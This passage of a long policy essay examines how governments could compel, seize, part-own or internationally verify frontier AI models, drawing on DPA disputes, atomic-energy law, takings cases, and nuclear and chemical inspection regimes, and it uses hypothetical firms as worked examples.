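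The government may choose its suppliers, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon could pick another AI vendor. It is harder to say when losing business becomes a penalty. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court distinguished between conditions that define what the government is paying for and conditions that control a recipient's speech elsewhere. Under that test, the Pentagon could insist on "all lawful uses" in its own contracts, but a boycott by every defence contractor goes far beyond those contracts.

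It is also the source of most of the pressure. Suppose Alder, which earns $3 billion a year, gets a quarter of that from customers that also work for the military. A six-month boycott would cost it $375 million, almost twice the full value of Anthropic's two-year agreement. Alder would lose that money even if it were certain to win in court after six months, because the usual lawsuit against a federal agency does not bring damages. An early injunction can prevent much of the loss, as Judge Lin's did for Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit's refusal shows that a company cannot count on getting one.

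### A threat that no court tested

A threat to use the DPA only has to be believable to work. Baker observed that a government can get a result just by having a power, without using it. A company deciding whether to resist would have to weigh an untested statute, possible prison terms for its managers and the loss of its largest customers. It might give in even if it thought the government would probably lose in court. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because there is no court case when a company gives in.

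The February threat did not change Anthropic's position, and it later weakened the government's case in California. To use the DPA, officials would have had to treat Claude as essential to national defence, but a few days later they called it a danger to national security. Judge Lin relied on that contradiction, and on Michael's friendly email, to conclude that officials did not really fear sabotage. Officials should therefore expect judges to treat their threats as evidence of motive.

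The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the next threat more believable. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The June export-control order gave developers another reason to believe such threats. Congress could reduce the pressure by amending the 2018 act to cover only deceptive or hostile conduct, and Title I to state whether an order may change a product or the terms of its sale. These amendments would still let the Pentagon buy from another company.

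## Seizure and public ownership

Seizure transfers a model to the state, or at least a copy that the state can use as it likes, whereas a company ordered to supply its model still owns it. The most complete American precedent is atomic energy. From 1946 the federal government owned all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964.

### The atomic monopoly

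In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it title to all "fissionable material" in the country, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The act itself transferred ownership, so officials did not have to sue for each batch. Previous owners had a right to just compensation. The AEC could let others possess the material for research or medical treatment, but it kept title. Unauthorised possession became a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

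The AEC also owned every plant that made the material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but its owner needed a licence to transfer it once it had been mined. Congress required state ownership only from the stage where the material became usable in a weapon. A similar law for AI might put the weights of the most capable models into public ownership and only license the chips.

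The act's secrecy rule covered much more than its ownership rule. "Restricted data" meant all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or generating power from it, unless the AEC released it. No official had to classify the information, so a physicist's private calculation could be secret from the moment he wrote it down, and such information became known as "born secret". Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

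Courts have hardly tested the rule that nuclear weapons information is secret from creation. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A law that made model weights secret from creation would be somewhat easier to defend, because a weights file doesn't explain ideas to a reader and nobody would arrive at the same numbers independently.

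The 1946 act also barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. It revoked existing patents of this kind in return for compensation, and required inventors to report such discoveries to the AEC within 60 days. The bar on weapons patents remains in force, according to the current text on OpenJurist.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 has a serious weakness as a precedent for AI because the government had built the nuclear industry itself. On 1 January 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants and laboratories of the Manhattan Project, the army's wartime bomb programme (Buck, 1983, *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*). There were few private owners to compensate, so the act mostly kept companies out of the field. Frontier AI developers already exist, and private investors have paid for their models.

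### Why Congress gave up ownership

The case for the government's nuclear monopoly had weakened by 1954. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, and the United States had enough uranium for its military needs. After an experimental reactor produced electricity in December 1951, companies could see a possible business in nuclear power. The AEC's own commissioners asked Congress for change. Time quoted their warning that continued "complete Government dominance" could alter American society as much as nuclear power itself.

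President Eisenhower wanted to share some atomic information with allies and bring in private money. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, he said the new law would eventually relieve taxpayers of the "enormous cost" of the commercial side of atomic energy. Companies could now own reactors under licence and see more of the technical data. But Congress refused to let them own the fuel, as a budget official complained in a letter published by the Eisenhower Foundation, so they had to lease it from the government.

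Leasing made less sense once nuclear power became an ordinary business. In December 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered a large reactor at Oyster Creek because it expected the plant to compete with fossil fuel without government help. Buck calls this the first reactor purchase made on purely economic grounds. President Johnson signed the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* in August 1964. In his *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, he called mandatory state ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". Utilities had to own their fuel from mid-1973.

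The government still controlled, through licences, who could possess nuclear fuel and how they used it. This is good evidence that a state can control a dangerous material without owning it, but weaker evidence that ownership was unnecessary in 1946, when there was no licensing system and no civilian industry to license. The government also kept the most sensitive parts for itself, including the weapons and, until the 1990s, uranium enrichment.

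### Drugs, patents and pathogens

Several narrower laws let officials take or suppress private property without taking over an industry.

Under 21 U.S.C. 334, the government can ask a federal court to condemn an adulterated or misbranded drug. The drug is the defendant, and a marshal seizes it. Anyone with an interest in it can join the case and demand a jury trial. If the government wins, the court can have the drug destroyed or sold, or return it to the owner, who must post a bond and correct the fault. The government pays no compensation, because it is removing an unlawful product rather than acquiring something for public use. In 1950 the Supreme Court allowed such seizures without a prior hearing because the owner gets one afterwards.

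Congress could make a dangerous model subject to the same procedure, but it would first have to define what makes a model unlawful. The marshal would also have to find every copy, a problem that doesn't arise with a batch of pills.

Patent law lets the state suppress an invention without acquiring it. If the head of an interested agency thinks publication would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent (Federal Register, 2025). An order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. Agencies imposed 356 orders and lifted 40 that year. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law, gives a later total of 6,543. Most orders concern inventions with some government connection, and only 18 of the orders issued in fiscal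 2025 bound private inventors.

An inventor whose patent application is placed under a secrecy order can claim compensation but must prove a loss, which is difficult when the invention has been kept secret. One couple with an idea for protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles received $63,000 after years of appeals and a lawsuit. Secrecy orders would rarely affect a frontier AI developer, because they apply to patent applications and a developer has no reason to include its model weights in one.

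The government can also use a patented invention without permission. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the patent owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" but can't get an order to stop the use. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to buy generic copies of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that Bayer had patented. Bayer cut its price from $1.77 a pill to 95 cents. The threat worked because other companies already knew how to make the drug. The government would gain little from using an AI developer's patents unless it also had the file containing the model's weights.

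The federal rules on dangerous pathogens come closest to what a government might want for AI. A laboratory that is refused registration must destroy any listed pathogen it holds or transfer it to a registered laboratory. The government does not take possession of the pathogen, so it does not have to guard it. In a small precedent for AI, the photo-app company Everalbum settled a Federal Trade Commission case in 2021 by agreeing to delete face-recognition models it had built from its users' photos. But deleting a model is much harder to verify than sterilising laboratory samples, which officials can watch.

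### Whether a president could seize a model today

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them producing. No statute authorised the order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held six to three that the order was unlawful.

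Later courts have mostly followed Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done:

- If Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has said nothing, the president may share some power with it, and the answer depends on the circumstances.
- If the act conflicts with the will of Congress, the president can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him alone.

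Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided other ways to obtain property and had chosen not to allow seizure as a general way of settling strikes. An order to seize a developer's weights without a statute might well fall into that group too. The original Defense Production Act of 1950 let the president requisition property needed for national defence, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. Since then presidents have had only the milder power to compel supply, which suggests that Congress did not intend them to take property. The government would reply that Congress has never considered weights.

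No current federal statute plainly authorises the seizure of weights. Officials could try several older ones.

| Law | What it lets officials take | Main obstacle for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act of 1948, section 18 (50 U.S.C. 3816) | Possession of a plant whose owner refuses a military order | It covers orders for "articles or materials" |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Property of foreigners involved in an attack on the United States | The leading developers are American |
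| Communications Act, section 706 | Control of communications networks in war or under threat of war | A model is not obviously a communications network |
| Ordinary search warrants | A copy of files, as evidence of a crime | Officials may keep it only for the case |

Section 18 is the most plausible legal basis for seizure. It lets the president place an order for something Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If the company refuses, the government can occupy and operate its plant in return for fair compensation. Officials could argue that a data centre is a "facility" and a model an "article". But occupying a data centre would not make the government the owner of the weights, and many developers rent their data centres from companies that have not refused an order. A court would also ask why a law about factories should cover one of the country's most valuable industries.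 If Congress wants the government to have this power, it should write a new law.

### What the government would have to pay

A new law would satisfy *Youngstown*, but the government would still have to pay. In *Horne*, the Supreme Court held that this duty covers movable property as well as land. Officials had demanded 47 percent of growers' raisin crop in one season and 30 percent in the next, to keep prices up. The Horne family refused and was billed about $484,000 for the value of the raisins, plus a penalty. The Court treated the $484,000 as the raisins' fair market value and rejected the argument that the government could deduct what growers gained from higher prices. By the same reasoning, the government probably couldn't reduce a developer's compensation on the ground that government custody made its model safer from theft.

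Fair market value is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It is hard to determine for frontier models because developers sell access and almost never sell the weights outright. It is harder still if the government takes only a copy, because the developer keeps the original. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1910 that the question is what the owner has lost, not what the taker has gained. If the government uses a copy only inside its own agencies, the developer may have lost little more than sales to those agencies.

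Suppose the government takes a copy of the model built by Alder, the invented company with a popular chatbot. Training it took 100,000 chips for 145 days, or 348 million chip-hours, which cost about $700 million at $2 an hour. Alder would have charged the government $100 million a year for a licence, and the model will be worth selling for another 18 months. Investors value the company at $60 billion, and its value falls by 15 percent when the news comes out.

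Suppose Alder also has to delete its own copies. It loses 18 months of sales at $3 billion a year, 40 percent of which it would have kept after running costs, and the company loses half its value.

| Measure | Government takes a copy | Alder must also delete its own copies |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $700 million | $700 million |
| Lost licence income | $150 million | $1.8 billion |
| Fall in company value | $9 billion | $30 billion |

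For the copy alone, the highest figure is 60 times the lowest. A court would probably start with the $150 million. Paying the training cost would overcompensate Alder for a model it can still sell. Courts rarely compensate a company for a fall in its value, and much of this fall might reflect fear that the government would take the next model too.

If Alder loses its copies too, the training cost is far too little compensation, because a successful product is worth more than it cost to make. The court might also look at the business as a whole. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the army had taken over an Omaha laundry during the Second World War, and its customers had gone elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the loss of customers as well as for the use of the building.

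Using the licence fee assumes that the government keeps its copy secure. If that copy leaked, Alder could lose most of what it earns from the model. Alder would then struggle to prove a second taking, because officials never meant to publish anything. A seizure law should therefore state in advance what the government owes after a leak.

The 1946 act offers one way to handle such disputes. The AEC set the price, and an owner who rejected it received half immediately and could sue for the rest. Under that rule, if officials offered Alder $150 million, it could take $75 million and go to court. This let the government act quickly while giving the owner some money upfront, although half of a low offer would not keep a company going for long.

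### After the weights change hands

Cedar, the hypothetical company that has trained a powerful model and sells nothing, would be the easiest target politically because no customers would be affected. If Congress passed a seizure law, Cedar might hand over its model with a sworn statement that it had deleted every other copy. Inspectors could search Cedar's machines for files with the same hash, but they would miss a slightly altered copy or a disk they didn't know about. Imprisoning people who keep a copy and rewarding employees who report one would probably achieve more than any technical search.

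The government would next need somewhere to run the model, since an order to surrender weights gives it no right to Cedar's rented chips. It would also need people who understood the system, and it could not force Cedar's engineers to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. The AEC avoided this problem by hiring private corporations to run its plants and laboratories. The government could similarly pay Cedar to operate the surrendered model. Officials would then decide how the model was used, but the same people as before could copy it.

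Without those people, the seized model would soon fall behind. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that frontier models lose their value within months, as newer ones appear. The Cairo Review makes a similar point about China, which can put much more pressure on its companies. A nationalised Chinese lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computers, so Beijing has reason to steer private developers rather than absorb them.

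A model in government custody might also leak. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos. State custody would also make a model a more attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

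Developers might also move abroad before a seizure law took effect. The 1946 act guarded against this by making it a crime to engage "directly or indirectly" in producing fissionable material outside the United States. An AI law could similarly forbid American companies to train frontier models abroad, and export controls could stop them from sending abroad any weights they already had. Neither measure would prevent a foreign engineer from going home and starting again. The main limit would then be the number of advanced chips available there.

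### Shares in the companies

The main American proposals of 2026 would take shares in AI companies but let the companies keep their model weights. In June Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies would pay the tax in shares to a public fund, which would get votes and board seats and eventually send money to citizens (Fortune, 2026). Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders he supported the principle but not the 50 percent rate.

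President Trump has floated a "partnership" in which the public would get "pieces" of AI companies, without giving details. His administration has acquired stakes in more than 20 companies since 2025 (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026, *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*). The best known is in the chipmaker Intel, where the government converted $8.9 billion of unpaid grants into about 10 percent of the company, at $20.47 a share, without votes or board seats. *Wind of change*, a newsletter essay, puts the later share price at around $120 and the gain at almost sixfold.

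David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposes the Sanders bill but concedes that the idea appeals even to conservatives, according to Ma (2026). Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told other technology executives that political momentum favoured nationalisation (Fortune, 2026).

Huddleston and DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, argue that Sanders's tax would probably be an unconstitutional taking, because owners would lose half their stock whatever it is called. The Supreme Court has repeatedly said that taxes are not takings, so the bill's bigger legal problem may be the Constitution's requirement that any direct tax on property be divided among the states by population. That would be absurd for a tax on a few companies, mostly in California. To avoid this rule, supporters would have to persuade a court that it is really a tax on doing business.

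### The case for a public project

People who want the government to control frontier AI directly have very different reasons. Schneier on Security proposes waiting until OpenAI and Anthropic fail financially, then turning them into national laboratories under democratic control. This would largely avoid the compensation problem, because the government could buy the companies cheaply, but it would still have to cover their running costs. Alder spends $14 billion on AI over three years, or about $4.7 billion a year. That is roughly half the recent annual budget of the National Science Foundation, and Congress would have to keep approving the money.

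Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) presents a related argument that development should be centralised because advanced AI could threaten a government's control of society and its monopoly on force. It leaves the legal route to centralisation as an open research question.

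*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes an alternative to literal nationalisation. If a single government project acquired most of the computing power suitable for training frontier models, nobody else could train one. The government could buy the chips as an ordinary customer and would not need to take any company's model weights. This would require a great deal of money, and developers would still have the models they had already trained.

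Opponents' strongest objection is that the government would be both owner and regulator. Huddleston and DeHaven expect regulators to hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of the government's shares. If the public owned half of Alder, a stop order that cut the company's value by 10 percent would cost the public fund $3 billion. They also fear that officials with board seats could influence what a chatbot says about them or get access to users' conversations. The R Street Institute adds that companies would put more effort into pleasing politicians, and cites OECD findings of politically motivated interference in state-owned firms.

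A passive stake like the one in Intel would reduce these dangers, since officials would have no votes. But it would do nothing for safety, because the public would have no say over what the company trained. Passive shares or an ordinary tax would be enough to share the profits, but the government needs power over training and release to prevent a catastrophe. It can get that power through licences and stop orders without becoming a shareholder, as it has in the nuclear industry since 1964.

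The case for a public project is stronger if even a well-regulated company should not make certain decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that private developers lose legitimacy once their choices could affect humanity as a whole. It considers a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States, that would do all frontier training at one site. Sharing decisions among several parties should make misuse less likely than if one company or government ran the project. But if the site were in the United States, the US government could still take control of it in a crisis, even if its partners objected.

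The Cairo Review argues that outright nationalisation would probably come only after a crisis. It lists four developments that could bring nationalisation closer: a model with alarming new abilities, a major training run that officials discovered too late, military dependence on private models, and a Chinese breakthrough. A government would be in a hurry in any of these cases, so Congress would do better to settle beforehand what officials may take, who must approve it and how the owner gets paid.

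## Inspection between states: nuclear and chemical treaties, and proposals for AI

A government that can stop or seize its own developers' models has no such power over developers abroad. If it slows its own industry, it will want proof that rival countries are slowing theirs. No treaty yet lets one state inspect another's AI developers, but states have let foreign inspectors into nuclear plants since the 1960s and into chemical plants since 1997.

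### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out most nuclear inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, all members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards.

Each state first declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors visit to check the declaration. After that, the plant's operator keeps accounts and regularly measures its whole stock, and inspectors calculate what is missing:

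material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the amount of nuclear material on record and the amount found should be zero for fuel rods, which inspectors can count one by one. It is rarely zero in a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes.

The IAEA judges a gap in nuclear material accounts against a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the common description of it as roughly enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb. The agency aims to detect the loss of that amount within one month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year if it needs further enrichment, according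 to a document on the NRC's website. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large.

Even the current figures are hard to meet in a large plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A measurement error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from opening it.

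Inspectors give a week's notice of routine visits, or 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. They can make some visits unannounced. They can normally go only to agreed points in declared plants. If the IAEA thinks the state's information is inadequate, it can request a special inspection of other places. The state can object, but it must admit the inspectors if the agency's 35-member board decides that access is essential and urgent.

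### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's declared nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and found its declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings on the same site that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to admit inspectors anywhere. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying away calutrons, large machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme the next month. Iraqi officials disclosed another project only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. It was a rushed effort, begun after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, to turn the country's declared reactor fuel into a bomb between inspections.

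Material accounting can confirm that declared stocks are intact, but it can't find a plant that nobody declared. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol to deal with this, and about 140 states now have one in force. These states also declare their uranium mines, their factories for centrifuge parts and their nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal past work with uranium or plutonium.

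The protocol is voluntary, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept much less than other states do. The agency's conclusions for those five cover only "selected facilities", according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Britain's protocol, published by the UK government (2018), mostly covers activities linked to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, have therefore never accepted the full system that people often propose as a model for AI.

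The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks on each other under a 1987 treaty banning medium-range missiles. Each kept inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. At Votkinsk in Russia, American inspectors could X-ray containers big enough to hold a banned missile but could not walk freely through the factory.

### North Korea refuses

In its first declaration, in 1992, North Korea reported about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors checked this claim by measuring americium in samples. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, and separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several separations over about three years. The inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium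 amounted to grams or kilograms.

American satellite photographs then showed two sites near the Yongbyon reactor that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider leaving.

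North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 but never let inspectors into the two sites. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. A deal with the United States that October froze the reactor until 2002. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had caught a false declaration within months, but no government was willing to accept the consequences of forcing North Korea to open the two sites.

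### The plan to own everything

American officials had predicted in 1946 that inspection alone would fail. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who later ran the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to plutonium plants. This would have made cheating much easier to prove, because any enrichment plant not run by the authority would have been a violation, and inspectors would not have had to work out what its owner intended.

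The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His version added punishments that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first. It abstained in December when a UN commission approved the plan, which then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

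Some researchers have proposed a single international site for all frontier AI training. This would give inspectors the same advantage, but it would also raise the same question of who gives up what first. In 1946 the United States asked other countries to accept controls before it gave up its nuclear lead, and the Soviet Union refused.

### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, any member that suspects another of a violation can itself demand an inspection anywhere in that member's territory. The director of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, must give the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country.

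The OPCW's 41-member council can block the inspection as frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours of receiving the request and by a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. The accusing and accused states can't take part in the decision. Unless the council blocks it, the inspection goes ahead, whereas the IAEA needs its board's support to compel one.

| Hours after inspectors arrive in the country | What happens |
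|---|---|
| 12 | The state must be recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | Latest time for bringing the inspectors to the edge of the site |
| 108 | Latest time for letting them in |
| 192 | End of the 84-hour inspection, if they entered at the last moment and nobody agreed to extend it |

A chemical company may have secrets unrelated to weapons, so the convention allows "managed access". The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a banned substance is present. It can also offer a random selection of rooms instead of the whole building. If it keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to prove in another way that nothing illegal is there.

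These rules would need rewriting for AI. Notice and delay could together last up to five days, and a developer can delete a model in minutes. Inspectors watching the gate may catch a lorry carrying nerve agent, but model weights can be sent out over a network. Logging off the computers would hide what an AI inspector had come to see.

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. A state that requests one may reveal its intelligence sources, look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and invite an inspection in return. After a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only to confirm the poison's identity. The US Congress weakened the system in 1998 by letting the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

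Inspectors have entered Syria without a challenge inspection. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals but never accepted the declaration as complete. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor cooperated. In an April report, the OPCW (2026) said its staff had visited 20 locations since March 2025, and that Syria may have been required to declare at least two of them. In May, SpaceWar reported that the inspectors had found chemicals and equipment, which were still being analysed. A challenge inspection under Assad might have found some of this earlier, but only if another state had known which place to name.

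### What an inspector would count for AI

A treaty on AI could track chips much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material, because few factories can make advanced chips and chips can't be copied like files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that the key plants in the supply chain register with a central verifier. Inspectors could then check the chips at each data centre against records of deliveries and removals.

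They would also have to count chip-hours, because lawfully held chips can be used for prohibited training runs. If a treaty forbade any training run above 10^26 operations, the equivalent of a significant quantity would be the computation for one such run. A hidden run would need about 2.9 million chip-days on chips like those in the registration example. The table applies the IAEA's three detection times.

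| Time before inspectors would notice | Chips for a whole hidden run (10^26) | Chips to add 10^25 to a declared model |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 96,000 | 9,600 |
| Three months | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| One year | 7,900 | 790 |

The last column matters because a violator could start from a lawful model. A developer whose model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could reach the limit with only 10^25 more. Uranium poses the same problem, since enriching it to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach the level a bomb requires.

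If each chip, with its share of cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, 96,000 chips need about 135 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. The 790 chips need 1.1 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months, so they are not designed to detect the smallest case in the table.

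Measurement error also grows with the size of the operation. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload in chip-hours and let auditors check the records. They think auditors could hold the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat. For a company with 132,000 of these chips, 6 percent of a year's computation is 10^26 operations, enough for one forbidden run. A company with a million chips could hide seven such runs. Inspectors have the same problem at Rokkasho, and the remedy is similar. They need to watch the machines as well as check the records.

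Computation is harder to control than plutonium in two respects. Inspectors could date North Korea's plutonium years later, but a chip looks the same after it has done forbidden work. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes little, while the computation needed to train an AI system of a given ability may fall. If it halved every year, a fixed limit on computation would be eight times too high after three years. Critics see an equally large error in the quantities the IAEA uses for nuclear material.

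### Which tools exist

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks: features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They consider the last three, which rely on people, the closest to ready. The technical layers could probably be evaded until engineers make substantial progress.

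| Tool | Stage in late 2026 | A way to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews | Could start soon | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Chip location checks | In commercial use | Faking the location |
| International chip register | Idea | Chips sold before it began, or smuggled |
| Foreign inspectors and cameras in data centres | Idea for AI, routine in nuclear plants | A data centre that nobody declared |
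| Power and current sensors | Laboratory experiments | A corrupt reference recording |
| Network taps and repeated calculations | Pilots on a few racks | Records designed to pass a partial check |
| Records made by the chip itself | Some components exist | A hidden flaw in the chip |

Location checks have advanced the furthest. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its location software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). NVIDIA gave no start date. The US Commerce Department can audit the results, but no international body can.

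One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond corresponds to about 20 miles each way. Voltgrid News cites an estimate that 20 miles is the best accuracy available, which is enough to tell Texas from Shanghai but not to distinguish two neighbouring data centres. The check also can't show who is using the chip.

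To verify what a chip is being used for, an inspector needs some information about the work itself. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson then used a program that learned the chip's current patterns when it was idle or answering users, and flagged everything else. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the operator alternated secret training with permitted work, the program detected all 188 attempts, typically within three seconds.

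It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each had such a sensor and the rate held, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They may still be able to distinguish these from a frontier training run, which would set off thousands of sensors together for weeks. The reference recording, from which the program learns what permitted work looks like, is a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model during that recording, the monitor can miss later training. Inspectors should therefore control the machine while the recording is made. A false first declaration would undermine nuclear accounting in the same way.

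Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, would give inspectors more detail. An inspector would repeat a sample of the declared calculations on a trusted machine and check whether the results match. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot on one rack of NVIDIA chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the failures as well as the successes. This is the right way to test the checks, because both companies have an interest in the technology succeeding.

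Chips could eventually keep trustworthy records of the computations they run. Many already check their software at start-up or encrypt data while processing it. But a state would have to trust that a foreign chipmaker had not built in a secret way to falsify the records or spy on the user. Existing chips might also need to be replaced.

People can reveal what instruments miss, as the defection from Iraq showed. A treaty could offer AI engineers money for evidence and a home abroad for themselves and their families. This works less well in a country that watches its engineers closely, and a small, loyal team might never produce a witness.

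### Choosing a rule that inspectors can check

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings for AI with the nuclear test talks of early 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. That summer the two countries agreed to ban tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal.

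AI negotiators face a similar choice. The easiest rule to verify would be to close large data centres altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require continuous checks on declared chip clusters. Chips would have to be switched off wherever the checks could not give enough assurance. Operators would therefore lose the use of their chips if doubts remained, whereas North Korea's refusal left the doubt unresolved and the reactor intact. The shutdowns would also stop a great deal of harmless work. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a pause agreed today would probably mean closing large data centres, backed by inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools aren't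 ready.

A milder rule would let data centres run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors would only have to recognise permitted work, as Kimpson's monitor does. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into this approach. Limits on training are harder to check but would let some training continue. Distillation also makes it harder to separate running a model from training one, because a company could legally collect a permitted model's answers and use them later in a hidden training run.

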